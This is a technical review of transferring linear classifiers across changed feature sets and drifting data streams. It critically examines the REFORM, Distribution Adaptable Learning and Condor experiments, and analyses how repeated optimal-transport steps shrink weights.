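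Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, add old examples to the target data in chunks, as long as the estimated reduction in prediction error justifies it. For a 5 per cent error rate, their formal test requires the estimate to be at least about 4.4 standard deviations above zero. They found this too cautious in practice and used 0.01 standard deviations in all their experiments, which is close to accepting any positive estimate.

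In simulations with 50 weights and 250 repetitions, the method stopped borrowing once the distance between the old and new weight vectors passed about 0.5, or once the source noise reached the level of the target noise. It did not perform worse than target-only ridge regression. On two real data sets it mostly stayed close to target-only training and helped mainly by preventing large losses. The method uses about 50 labels for validation, and the experiments use at least 100 target examples. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) tests as few as 40 target examples per class, and its method matches the target-only method when the source is uninformative, though over only 10 trials.

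Other tests compare the tasks themselves. *Testing relevant difference in high-dimensional linear regression with applications to detect transferability* (2025) builds on a test of whether the old and new coefficients are equal. *Adaptive Two-Sample Testing for Regression Discrepancy and Model Misspecification in High Dimensions* (2026) tests whether they differ by more than a tolerance $\Delta$, with the null hypothesis that they do not. With few labels, this test rarely rejects the null, so nearly every source passes. The paper also describes the reverse test, whose null hypothesis is that the tasks are too different. With few labels, almost no source would pass that test, and the user would train from scratch. The result then depends more on the choice of null hypothesis than on the data, and the reverse test is the safer choice when harm would be serious.

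Unlabelled items cannot, in general, make up for missing target labels. Redko and colleagues list seven hardness results for domain adaptation. Five include impossibility proofs, all for learners without target labels.

An earlier transition, already suggested as a guide for choosing $\lambda$, can also be used to test whether reuse does harm. Before reusing the 2013 classifier on 2014 papers, someone can hide all but twenty of the 2013 labels, build one classifier that reuses the 2012 weights and another from scratch, and score both on the several hundred papers whose labels were hidden. Repeating this with other sets of twenty gives an estimate of how often reuse does harm and by how much, with enough test papers to detect a five-point loss. The test will miss any kind of change that occurs in 2014 but did not occur in 2013.

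## What have the experiments with transported classifiers found?

Twenty labels are rarely enough to tell whether reuse has helped. Researchers can find out by taking a fully labelled data set, hiding all but a few labels from the learner, and testing it on the examples whose labels were hidden. Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used this method, and most of the direct evidence on transported linear classifiers comes from their two papers.

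### Nine data sets that share a tenth of their features

For each of nine public data sets, Ye and colleagues randomly assigned 45 per cent of the features to the old task only, 45 per cent to the new task only, and 10 per cent to both. For the old task, they trained a least-squares classifier with a tuned penalty on half of the items. From the other half, they drew two labelled items per class for training and used 80 per cent of the items for testing. They repeated this 30 times per data set and used EMIT to produce the feature descriptions.

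The table gives mean accuracies. In the "zeros" column, the prior keeps the old weights of the shared features and sets all other weights to zero. In the "transported" column, those other weights come from the transport plan, and the prior stays fixed. The last two columns show variants that also learn a scale from the new labels or refit the plan to them.

| Data set | From scratch | Zeros | Transported | Learned scale | Refitted plan |
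|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caltech30 (object pictures) | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.262 | 0.248 |
| reut8 (news stories) | 0.570 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| spambase (e-mails) | 0.644 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| waveform (simulated waves) | 0.344 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| colic (sick horses) | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
| credit-g (loan applicants) | 0.545 | 0.606 | 0.558 | 0.609 | 0.598 |
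| mfeat_fou (handwritten digits) | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.355 | 0.488 | 0.480 |
| optdigits (handwritten digits) | 0.229 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 0.572 | 0.495 |
| spectf (heart scans) | 0.301 | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.569 | 0.634 |
| Mean of the nine | 0.409 | 0.526 | 0.508 | 0.573 | 0.568 |

The largest gain, 12 points on average, comes from adding the simplest prior, which keeps the old weights of the shared features, a tenth of the total. Some of that may come from the choice of baseline, since the classifier trained from scratch is an ordinary support vector machine and all the others minimise squared loss. The baseline is also very poor on some data sets. On the heart scans, which have two classes, reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of 0.699, more than any method in the table achieved. On the credit data, 70 per cent of the applicants are good risks, so calling everybody a good risk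 would score 0.70, but no method got beyond 0.61. All the methods had the same handicap, because a training sample with two items from each class contains no information about how common the classes are. Still, even the best classifier on such a data set is not accurate enough to use.

The fixed transported prior beats zeros on only three of the nine data sets and is 1.8 points worse on average. Each mean comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is the standard deviation across trials divided by $\sqrt{30}$. Only the 3-point win on mfeat_fou, at about seven standard errors, is clearly larger than the noise. The wins on colic and spectf are each smaller than one standard error. The losses on caltech30, waveform and optdigits each exceed six standard errors, and the loss on credit-g is a little over two. These standard errors are somewhat too small because the trials reuse the same items,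 but only a large correction would reverse the overall result.

The variants that learn from the labels do better. The learned scale has higher mean accuracy than zeros on seven data sets. In t-tests against zeros at the 95 per cent level, the learned scale has five wins, four ties and no losses, and the refitted plan has six wins, one tie and two losses. Against the classifier trained from scratch, each variant wins eight times and ties once.

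The learned scale beats zeros by 4.7 points on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from waveform, mfeat_fou and optdigits, where it is 10 to 16 points. On the other six data sets the average gain is 0.3 points. On two of the three data sets with large gains, the fixed transported prior did worse than zeros, so averaging the weights of similar features cannot be what helped there. Ye and colleagues read the gain as proof that scale and sign need adjusting. But when its two steps run to convergence, the learned-scale variant ignores the signs of the transported weights and amounts to a weaker penalty towards zero, so a lower default penalty in the zeros method might have produced part of the same gain. Running the zeros method with several penalty strengths, and the learned scale with the signs of the transported weights shuffled, would have separated the two explanations.

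Ye and colleagues say that their approaches beat the others on eight of the nine data sets, which is true if only the better variant is counted on each. The learned scale is best on four data sets and the refitted plan on another four. The gap between them can be wide: the learned scale scores 0.609 against the refitted plan's 0.497 on waveform, and 0.696 against 0.745 on the news stories. A user with two labels per class has no reliable way to choose between them. On the ninth data set, credit-g, OPID wins by 0.001. OPID is an earlier method by Hou and Zhou for feature sets that gain and lose members. It needs special training on the old task, and its average over the nine data sets is 0.476, below that of the zeros method.

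The design is easier than practice because both halves of the items come from the same data set, so there is no concept drift, meaning that labels depend on the underlying items in the same way before and after. The random split makes matching features harder, because no new feature has a true successor. The EMIT descriptions use every item of each task, including the unlabelled test items. That is fair when the items to be sorted are already available, as with a year's conference papers, but not when they arrive one at a time.

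On mfeat_fou, reut8 and spambase, Ye and colleagues also raised the shared portion from 10 to 60 per cent and the labels from two to twenty per class. Accuracy generally rose with both, and the two variants still ranked at or near the top.

### Film reviewers and conference papers

In the two real tasks, the features change naturally. The first task sorts users into five levels of quality, which Ye and colleagues derived from the average share of helpful votes on a user's reviews. They carried one classifier from 2000–2002 to 2003–2005 and another from 2003–2005 to 2006–2008, with only a few labelled users in the later period. In the second task, they carried the ten-class paper classifier from 2013 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2015. The competitors were classifiers trained from scratch with both kinds of loss, the zeros prior, the fixed transported prior, OPID, and HFA, which learns from old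 and new examples together.

Ye and colleagues present the results in bar charts and conclude that REFORM beat the other methods on both tasks. On the reviewer task, most competitors varied a lot from run to run, while the refitted plan was stable. Their discussion does not compare the fixed transported prior with a prior of zeros on these tasks, which would isolate the effect of the correspondence. The correspondence may matter less here than in the table above, since many words in one year's machine-learning papers return the next year and keep their old weights.

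On the papers, averaging REFORM's scores equally with those of a least-squares classifier trained from scratch raised accuracy further. The algebra of the closed form explains what this average is. If both classifiers use the same $\lambda$, then

$$\tfrac12W(W_0)+\tfrac12W(0)=(\tilde X^\top\tilde X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\tilde X^\top\tilde Y+\lambda\,\tfrac12W_0\big)=W\big(\tfrac12W_0\big),$$

where $W(P)$ is the solution with prior $P$. The average is the same as a single classifier with the prior at half strength, $c=\tfrac12$ in the notation of the shrinking factor. So the improvement suggests that the full-strength prior was too strong on these papers, as theory predicts for a prior that contains errors. If the two penalties differed, the equality is only approximate.

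### Eleven data sets with labels for 1 per cent of items

Xu and colleagues keep the features fixed and let their distribution change. They split each of eleven data sets into a sequence of batches and train the source classifier on the first, which is fully labelled. Each later batch is a target task with labels for 1 per cent of its items. There are two to four of these per data set, 39 in total. They report 33 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses for their methods, counting both the least-squares and the cross-entropy versions.

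One per cent gives very few labels on some of these data sets. The weather data have about thirty labels per batch for eight features, which is enough. The office pictures, AWDC, have ten classes and about 630 pictures per collection on average, so a typical batch has six labels and at least four classes have no labelled example. The Cross-dataset Testbed has 40 classes and at most 40 labels per batch. A classifier trained from scratch cannot learn a class without labelled examples, but any classifier previously trained on the same classes has some information about all of them. Almost any form of reuse should therefore beat training from scratch on the two image data sets.

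The drift is mostly artificial. Twelve of the 39 tasks use e-mails, daily weather readings and electricity prices, which have a real order in time. Fifteen use separate collections that Xu and colleagues placed in a sequence, such as faces in five poses, or Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The change from books to DVDs is abrupt rather than a gradual drift. The other twelve use Waveform, Magic and Poker hand, which are static files of simulated waves, simulated telescope readings and hands of cards. Xu and colleagues say they split these files by arrival time, but the distribution of hands dealt at random from a full deck doesn't change over time. These tasks may contain no drift.

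The table shows nine of the 39 tasks. "Transport only" uses the transported prior without the graph penalty on score differences between neighbouring items, "graph only" uses the penalty without the prior, and "both" is the full method with squared loss. The last column shows the best result from four established domain-adaptation methods.

| Task | From scratch | Transport only | Graph only | Both | Best domain adaptation |
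|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, task 1 | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.788 | 0.768 |
| Weather, task 4 | 0.647 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.756 | 0.715 |
| Magic, task 1 | 0.642 | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.791 | 0.726 |
| Magic, task 3 | 0.644 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.761 | 0.702 |
| Magic, task 4 | 0.640 | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Poker hand, task 1 | 0.404 | 0.454 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.445 |
| AWDC, task 1 | 0.131 | 0.320 | 0.115 | 0.487 | 0.374 |
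| AWDC, task 3 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.388 | 0.223 |
| Cross-dataset Testbed, task 1 | 0.376 | 0.248 | 0.029 | 0.597 | 0.450 |

The full method has the highest accuracy in every row and beats training from scratch by 11 to 36 points. Transport alone beats training from scratch on four of the nine tasks, by 4 to 19 points, and matches it on Magic. It falls 13 points behind on the Testbed and 8 points behind on the third AWDC task, where its accuracy of 0.100 is what guessing among ten classes would give. It is also less accurate than the best domain-adaptation method on every task except Poker hand.

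Xu and colleagues conclude that both the transport term and the graph penalty contribute, and that transport contributes more. In these nine rows both terms do contribute, though on Poker hand adding transport to the graph penalty gains only 0.3 points. The rows don't show that transport contributes more. Transport alone is clearly better than the graph penalty alone on two tasks (the first AWDC task and the Testbed), clearly worse on two others, and within a point of it on the remaining five.

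Even on the two tasks where transport looks much stronger, the gap may come from the ablation. If "graph only" is the published formula with the reuse term deleted, it loses both the pull towards the old weights and the penalty that keeps weights small. The Testbed has 4,096 features and at most 4,000 items per batch, so without that penalty the matrix in the closed form has no inverse and the computed weights can be numerical noise. An accuracy of 0.029 is very close to the 0.025 expected from guessing among 40 classes. A fair ablation would replace the transported prior with zero and keep the penalty.

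On Magic, neither the transport term nor the graph term alone improves on training from scratch, but together they add 12 to 15 points. The paper does not explain why. In the public Magic file, about 65 per cent of the records belong to one class. If the 10,000 records used here have a similar mix, then training from scratch, transport only and graph only all do about as well as always predicting that class, and only the full method does better. On Poker hand, about half of all hands belong to the class "nothing", so always predicting that class scores about 0.50. Training from scratch and transport only score below that, and the full method scores 2 points above it.

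The cross-entropy version is much less reliable than the least-squares version. It scored 0.025 on the Testbed task and 0.100 on the third AWDC task, both exactly chance, while the least-squares version scored 0.597 and 0.388. The cross-entropy objective is convex and has the same prior and graph terms, so the most likely cause is the gradient descent, whose first step size of 0.1 can be far too large with hundreds or thousands of features.

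### The comparison that is missing

The features never change in these experiments, so the old weights can serve as the prior unchanged. Xu and colleagues did not test this method, with or without the graph penalty.

| Prior | Without graph penalty | With graph penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | From scratch | Not tested with the ordinary penalty |
| Old weights, untouched | Not tested | Not tested |
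| Old weights, transported | Transport only | Full method |

Without the middle row, the experiments are evidence for biased regularisation combined with unlabelled data, but they don't show whether the transport plan helps, hurts or has no effect.

There are reasons to expect transport to do harm on some of the data sets. A single neural network produced the Testbed's 4,096 features for all three picture collections, so each feature already measures the same thing in all of them and needs no rearranging. If the Magic records have no time order, the old classifier learned from about 3,300 labelled readings with the same distribution as the new ones. Used unchanged, it would be hard to beat with seventeen labels, but after transport it did no better than training from scratch, so transport appears to have made it worse.

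One possible cause is too much entropy in the transport plan. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha$ for both the strength of the entropy term and the strength of the pull towards the prior, and they give its default as 1. If the entropy strength $\varepsilon$ were also 1, the plans would be badly blurred. With a Gaussian kernel, the cost between two features is at most 2, so the similarity $e^{-Q/\varepsilon}$ of the worst match would be at least $e^{-2}$, about a seventh of the best. Even if each true match had a cost of 0 and every other pair a cost of 2, the true match would get a share of only 0.45 with Magic's ten features and 0.015 with the 500 words of the e-mail data. The transported weights for the e-mail data would then be little more than the average weight of each class. A smaller $\varepsilon$ for the plan would avoid this, and the paper may have used one.

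REFORM's experiments include a control without transport, the zeros method, in which the shared features keep their old weights. The fixed transported prior mostly did worse than this control.

### Competitors with borrowed labels

The domain-adaptation methods in the last column were designed for a source task with full labels, but in the streams only the first batch has them. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each method the previous batch with the labels the method itself had predicted, so errors carried over from one batch to the next. On the face pictures, which have 68 classes, the accuracy of transfer component analysis, one of these methods, fell from 0.112 on the first task to 0.023 on the fourth.

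The first task of each stream is the fairest test, since the source labels are still the true ones. The full method wins there too, by 2 points on Weather, 6.5 on Magic, 7 on Poker hand, 11 on AWDC and 15 on the Testbed. By the last task, its lead grows to 4 points on Weather, 10 on Magic and 16.5 on AWDC. Some of this growth probably comes from the borrowed labels, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why these methods decline. They saw the same pattern after splitting the electricity and weather data into ten tasks instead of four.

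The last experiment controls the drift exactly by mixing two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and raising the second collection's share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Going from USPS to MNIST, the full method scored between 0.561 and 0.601 on three of the tasks, where no domain-adaptation method scored above 0.273. These are large margins over methods that were learning from their own errors. The comparison again leaves out the old classifier without transport.

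### Default settings and the authors' own tests

Neither team tuned any method on the new tasks, which was reasonable with so few labels but affects the results. Xu and colleagues kept the same two penalty strengths for every data set, whether it has 8 features or 4,096, and used the settings that the original papers suggest for the competitors. In the Gaussian model of regression with independent features, a penalty strength shared by both methods cannot change which one wins, but unequal tuning can. Here each method has its own default. The people who chose the new method's default could also check how it performed on these data sets, as authors almost always can, but nobody did the same for the competitors.

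The two teams are also connected, since Zhou, a co-author of REFORM, wrote OPID with Chenping Hou, a co-author of Distribution Adaptable Learning. A small group of researchers has therefore built the methods, chosen the data sets and run the comparisons. No one seems to have published an independent replication of either paper's accuracy results.

The 2021 journal version of REFORM, *Heterogeneous Few-Shot Model Rectification With Semantic Mapping*, extends the tests to few-shot image classification, with only a handful of labelled pictures per class, and to tasks whose classes differ. It uses descriptions of features or labels that are either learned or defined in advance, and again reports that the method is effective. For new classes, the transport runs over the columns of the weight matrix instead of the rows. If $T$ is a plan between $C_2$ new classes and $C_1$ old ones, the prior becomes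 $C_2W_{\text{old}}T^\top$, so a new class starts from an average of the weights of similar old classes. *Co-Transport for Class-Incremental Learning* (2021) transports classifiers between class sets in the same way, on the grounds that related classes depend on similar features. It shares two authors, Ye and Zhan, with REFORM, so it is not fully independent work. It also matches classes, whereas the streams and the word lists need features to be matched.

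### What others do with a changed feature set

Later papers mention REFORM more often than they test it. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) discusses it alongside biased regularisation with zeros for the missing weights, the same pair as in the table of nine data sets. The survey also describes Pseudo-Feature, which trains a model on the new data to predict a column that the old data lack. This method needs the old data, and the survey considers it resource-intensive when the feature sets differ more widely.

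*Beimingwu* (2024) describes a working market of reusable models in the spirit of Zhou's learnware programme, and it does not transport weights. For a model with a different feature set, the system first maps the new items into the model's input format, then runs the model, and then adds its predictions to the new items as extra features. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, learns from the few labels how to use them. If $s(x)$ is the old model's score for an item, the new score for one class has the form

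$$f(x)=v^\top x+a\,s(x).$$

Biased regularisation fixes $a$ at 1 and learns only the correction $v$. Here $a$ is also learned from the labels, so it can shrink to 0 when the old model is irrelevant and become negative when the old model is reversed. With one old score per class, this adds a few parameters, whereas REFORM's learned scale has one for every added feature and class. Mapping errors remain because the old model still runs on estimated inputs.

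*Closed Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Chizzari et al., 2026) compares adaptation with direct training on target labels, at the same budget, for detecting attacks on connected devices when the old and new data have different features but the same classes. Adaptation won in some settings, direct training won in others, and in the rest the winner depended on how scarce the labels were. The study bears on adaptation in general but does not test REFORM, because none of its methods transports a weight matrix. No one outside the teams that proposed transported classifiers has yet tested them in this way, at equal budget and across several settings.

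## What happens when weights are carried through many successive changes?

Most streams in the experiments with transported classifiers have only two to four batches after the first, but a classifier in regular use may have to follow its data through dozens. At each batch, Distribution Adaptable Learning transports the weights fitted on the previous batch and uses the result as the new prior. An error in one transport plan therefore carries into every later prior until labels correct it.

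### Repeated averaging pulls the weights together

In the three-weight example, the blurred plan gave each new weight 0.8 of its true match and 0.1 of each of the other two. This is the same as 0.7 of the true match plus 0.3 of the mean of all three. The mean itself never changes, so each transport multiplies a weight's deviation from the mean $\bar w$ by 0.7, and after $t$ steps

$$w_t-\bar w=0.7^{\,t}\,(w_0-\bar w).$$

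After five steps, 17 per cent of each weight's deviation from the mean remains, so the weights $2$, $-1$ and $0.5$ have become $0.75$, $0.25$ and $0.5$. The second weight turns positive at the fourth step. The table gives the remaining share for other strengths of the entropy term.

| $\varepsilon$ | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
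| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

A blur that causes a 5 per cent loss in one step causes a 42 per cent loss over ten. The one-step loss is easy to overlook in an experiment with two batches.

Other balanced plans behave similarly. When both periods have the same number of features, the sum of squared deviations from the mean weight can never grow, and it shrinks whenever the plan averages unequal weights. Real plans mix similar features more than dissimilar ones, so weight differences between similar features shrink faster. If the costs separate spam words from office words so well that only 1 per cent of the mass leaks between two equally large groups, the difference between the groups' mean weights keeps 90 per cent of its size after five steps, while differences between words within a group may be gone after one or two.

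New labels counteract the shrinkage. Suppose the right weights stay constant, the labels have no noise, and each updated weight comes from the labels with share $a$ and from the transported prior with share $1-a$. The remaining deviation is then $r_t=a+(1-a)\,0.7\,r_{t-1}$.

| Share of the labels, $a$ | Deviation after 5 batches | Deviation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
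| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

If the old weights had been used as the prior without transport, every entry would be 1. The blur keeps doing harm because each batch of labels restores only part of what the latest plan removed, and restores nothing for words that appear in none of the batch's labelled items.

A plain plan without entropy avoids the shrinkage, but its wrong matches compound. If each plan mismatches 5 per cent of the features, about 40 per cent of the weights will be on the wrong features after ten steps. That is just past the 38 per cent at which even the best source in the earlier regression example stopped beating ridge regression. Computing one plan directly from the first batch to the current one would blur the weights and mismatch features only once. It needs only the first batch's feature descriptions, but it discards whatever the classifier has learned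 from the labels in between, and the features may have drifted too far for a reliable match.

### A bound on the length of the path

Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the whole sequence of classifiers. Let $w_j(k)$ be the weight vector of class $j$ after batch $k$, with $K$ batches of $l$ labelled items each. The loss is at most $B$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of score, and no feature vector is longer than 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

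$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(R_k(W_k)-\hat R_k(W_k)\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,L}{K}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\,\|w_j(k)-w_j(k-1)\|\;+\;B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2l}} .$$

The left side is the average gap between the risk and the training error. The double sum is the total distance the weights travel, summed over the classes. The theorem formalizes the idea that a classifier whose weights move little from batch to batch has little room to overfit.

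The path term contains no $l$, so it does not shrink as labels accumulate. For each step, the proof bounds how well a classifier can match random signs when its weights lie in a ball around the old weights that just reaches the new ones. The signs mostly cancel, which is why the one-step bound had a factor of $1/\sqrt l$. Here the proof replaces the signed terms with their absolute values, which cannot cancel, so the factor disappears. With $L=1$, the path term is below 0.1 only if all the class vectors together move less than 0.035 per batch, whether a batch has ten labels or a million. With 400 labels, keeping the cancellation would make the term 20 times smaller.

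Xu and colleagues describe the path length in terms of the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how far a model's probability distribution moves when its parameters change. For a probabilistic classifier, changing the weight of a word that never occurs adds nothing to the usual Fisher-Rao distance, because no prediction changes. But their derivation equates a squared difference between distributions with the squared distance between weight vectors. This turns the matrix that should encode the effect on predictions into the identity, so the path length is ordinary Euclidean length, and a change to the unused word's weight adds as much length as an equal change to any other weight.

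That measure works poorly for transported weights. If the new data contain the same three features in a different order, perfect transport turns $(2,-1,0.5)$ into $(-1,0.5,2)$. The classifier makes the same predictions as before, but its weights have moved by 3.7. Once repeated blurring has reduced all the weights to their mean, they stop moving, so the path term is zero even though the classifier has lost what it learned. Measuring each step from the transported prior instead of the old weights would fix the first problem but not the second, because the theorem bounds a gap, and a useless classifier can have a small gap.

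### Slow drift favours small steps

How much reuse can help depends on the pace of change. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens suddenly, from gradual drift, in which old and new data overlap for a while, and incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages. In recurring drift, earlier conditions return.

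A prior helps most when drift is incremental. Suppose the right value of one coefficient moves by $\delta$ in every batch, the old weight is the prior, and there is no blur. Let $v$ be the variance of the estimate from one batch of labels alone, and let $a$ be the weight the update gives that estimate. In the long run, the updated weight lags behind the right value by $\delta(1-a)/a$, and its noise has variance $v\,a/(2-a)$.

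| Share of the labels, $a$ | Lag | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $4\delta$ | $0.11\,v$ |
| 0.5 | $\delta$ | $0.33\,v$ |
| 1 (each batch on its own) | 0 | $v$ |

With $a=0.2$, reuse has lower squared error than training from scratch when $\delta$ is below $0.24\sqrt v$. With $a=0.5$, the limit rises to $0.82\sqrt v$. The penalty should therefore be weaker when the drift is faster, since a penalty that worked under slow drift can make reuse worse than training from scratch.

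Small steps also help when the new batches have no labels. In gradual self-training, the current classifier labels the next batch, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the error after $T$ steps is at most $e^{cT}$ times the initial error, for some constant $c$. Adapting directly to the last distribution can give 0 per cent accuracy when $T$ is 2 or more. The paper also constructs a worst case in which the error of gradual self-training grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the error doubled at every step, an initial 1 per cent would become 32 per cent after five steps.

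*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) obtains a much better bound under weaker assumptions. It limits how much any classifier's error can differ between two consecutive batches by the distance between their distributions, then treats the sequence as online learning, in which a learner updates after each new piece of data. The result also bears on which intermediate distributions make the best path, so it could help someone decide when to collect each batch.

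Labelled examples can also be transported step by step. In *Forward-Backward Splitting for Optimal Transport Based Problems*, Ortiz-Jiménez, El Gheche and colleagues (2019) started with 500 labelled points from two interlocking half-moons. The pattern then rotated by 18 degrees with each new batch of 50 unlabelled points. At each step they used optimal transport, as Courty and co-workers do, to move the labelled points from their previous transported positions, and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the result. This gave better accuracy than matching the original points to each batch directly. Keeping the accuracy up also required a penalty on sudden changes in the moved positions, because a penalty on mixing points of different classes was not enough by itself.

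This chain of plans also averages, but it doesn't have to collapse, because the moved points are averages of points in the latest batch and each batch supplies new positions. For a feature with a standard normal distribution and squared-distance costs, the spread of the moved points settles at $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$ of the true spread, which is 87 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Transported weights have only the labels to keep them from collapsing.

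Methods that move examples must keep them, and most also cannot map a point that was absent when the transport plan was computed (Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Gouy-Pailler, 2026, *Learning Transferable Representations Across Distributional Shifts via Koopman Operator and Optimal Transport*). A transported weight matrix, by contrast, can score any new item immediately.

### Features that disappear for good

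When a sensor wears out and another replaces it, the two may run side by side for a while. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) uses this overlap to learn how to recover the old readings from the new ones. With $B$ items that have both sets of features, least squares gives a matrix $M$:

$$\min_M\ \sum_{i=1}^B\big\|x_i^{\text{old}}-M^\top x_i^{\text{new}}\big\|^2 .$$

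After the old sensors are gone, the old classifier runs on the recovered readings $M^\top x^{\text{new}}$. This gives the same scores as applying the transported weights $Mw_{\text{old}}$ to the new readings, with $M$ replacing the rescaled transport plan $d_2T$. Because the entries of $M$ can be negative and its rows can have any sum, it can handle a change from metres to centimetres, or a reversed sign, without any labels. However, estimating $M$ requires items measured with both the old and new sensors, and if there are fewer of these items than new features, many different matrices fit equally well.

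The method keeps the old classifier on recovered features alongside a new one that learns from the new features, and combines their predictions. *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2020) describes the aim of such methods as good performance both at the start of a new feature set and at any later time. The 2017 experiments show why one model alone may not achieve that. Reuse beat training from scratch on nine short streams but lost on nearly all of the long streams, which consist of Reuters news texts. The errors in the recovered features keep adding up while the new model goes on learning.

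Recovering weights through several replacements in a row also shrinks them. Suppose every sensor measures the same quantity with its own independent noise, and the noise makes up 10 per cent of the variance of the readings. The best prediction of an old reading is then 0.9 times the new one. After five replacements without labels, the old weight has shrunk to $0.9^5=0.59$ of its original value. A direct map from the first sensor to the sixth would again use 0.9, but nobody can fit that map because those two sensors never ran together.

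Sensors rarely all fail on the same day, and *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (2019) deals with features that vanish at different times, so that no period has complete readings of both the old and new feature sets. It contrasts an overlapping period with the overlapping features that REFORM and some other methods assume. In practice, the kind of overlap in the data determines which methods can be used. Keyword lists from 2013 and 2014 share many words, but no 2013 paper also has a 2014 keyword vector. A replaced sensor network may share no features with the old one and still have a week of readings from both.

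### When an old pattern returns

A single chain of classifiers forgets. If shoppers behave differently every December, the weights fitted last December have passed through eleven further updates by the time they would be useful again. Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, keep the old models instead. Their method, Condor, stores up to 25 linear classifiers and gives each a weight $\beta_j$. After every item, once its label is known, the method updates the weights by

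$$\beta_j\leftarrow\beta_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss of model $j$ on that item and $\eta$ sets the speed. The prediction is the weighted average of all the models' predictions.

Suppose two models have average losses of 0.1 and 0.5 per item. With $\eta=0.33$, the value the theory suggests for two models and 50 items, the better one has 79 per cent of the weight after ten items and over 99 per cent after fifty. When a drift detector raises an alarm, or after 50 items at the latest, Condor trains a new model by biased regularisation towards $\sum_j\beta_jw_j$ and adds it to the pool. It then drops the oldest model if the pool is full and resets the $\beta_j$ to equal values.

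The analysis shows what a returning pattern is worth. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best old model on the items up to the next update. With $k$ models in the pool, the combined prediction loses at most

$$\sqrt{2L^*\ln k}+\ln k$$

more than that model, provided that $\eta$ suits $L^*$, which nobody knows in advance. For 25 models and a perfect old match, the extra loss is at most 3.2 however many items arrive. The general guarantee, which assumes nothing about the old models, allows 9.0 over 50 items and grows with the square root of their number.

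The theorem about newly trained models is less convincing. Like the earlier results on biased regularisation, it gives a gap of order $1/m$ for $m$ labels when the combined old model has low risk. But it also assumes that the regulariser's value on the model weights $\beta_j$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. If the weights add up to 1 and the regulariser is the sum of their squares, this value is at least $1/25$ for 25 models. It is close to 1 when one model dominates, which is what the updates are meant to achieve.

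Zhao and colleagues tested Condor on 22 streams against three ensembles and two other methods that reuse models. It had the highest accuracy on 16 streams and came second on four more.

| Stream | Condor | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| E-mail, 913 features | 91.6 | 83.4 |
| Electricity prices | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Power supply | 72.8 | 74.1 |
| Artificial, circular boundary | 68.4 | 84.8 |

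The stream in the last row has a circular true boundary, which no linear classifier can follow. The tests favour Condor because it receives every item's label right after the prediction, whereas Distribution Adaptable Learning had labels for 1 per cent of items. Condor's pool holds 25 models of at most 50 items each, so it covers at most the last 1,250 items. If a pattern returns after 2,000 items, its own model is no longer in the pool, although later priors may have preserved some of it.

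A pool would also suit transported weights. Each stored matrix could go straight from its own batch to the current one, so it would be blurred only once rather than at every change. The loss-based weights would show within a few dozen labels which matrix still works.

### Sudden change and the decision to retrain

An abrupt change is the worst case for a prior. Suppose the right value of a coefficient flips from $1$ to $-1$ between two batches, and the labels have a share of 0.2 in each update. The table compares reusing the last weight throughout, training every batch from scratch with the same penalty, and restarting from zero at the change and then reusing as before.

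| Batches after the change | Reuse throughout | From scratch each time | One reset, then reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.49 |
| 5 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| 10 | −0.79 | −0.20 | −0.89 |

Plain reuse has the wrong sign for three batches, then overtakes training from scratch by the fifth. A single reset beats both, but a reset after a false alarm shrinks a correct weight to 0.2 of its value. The benefit of resetting therefore depends on recognising when a change has occurred. Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2020) state in the journal version of the Condor paper that no method can produce a good model if the distribution can change arbitrarily.

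Cossu and colleagues add that old knowledge needs different treatment under real and virtual drift. Under real drift, the new rule contradicts the old one, so a method that tries to fit both gets conflicting signals and may not converge. Under virtual drift, the old rule still holds, but if the data concentrate in a region that used to be rare, a model that learned the rule only roughly there needs an update. Real drift may also affect only part of the feature space, and discarding the whole model then loses knowledge that is still correct.

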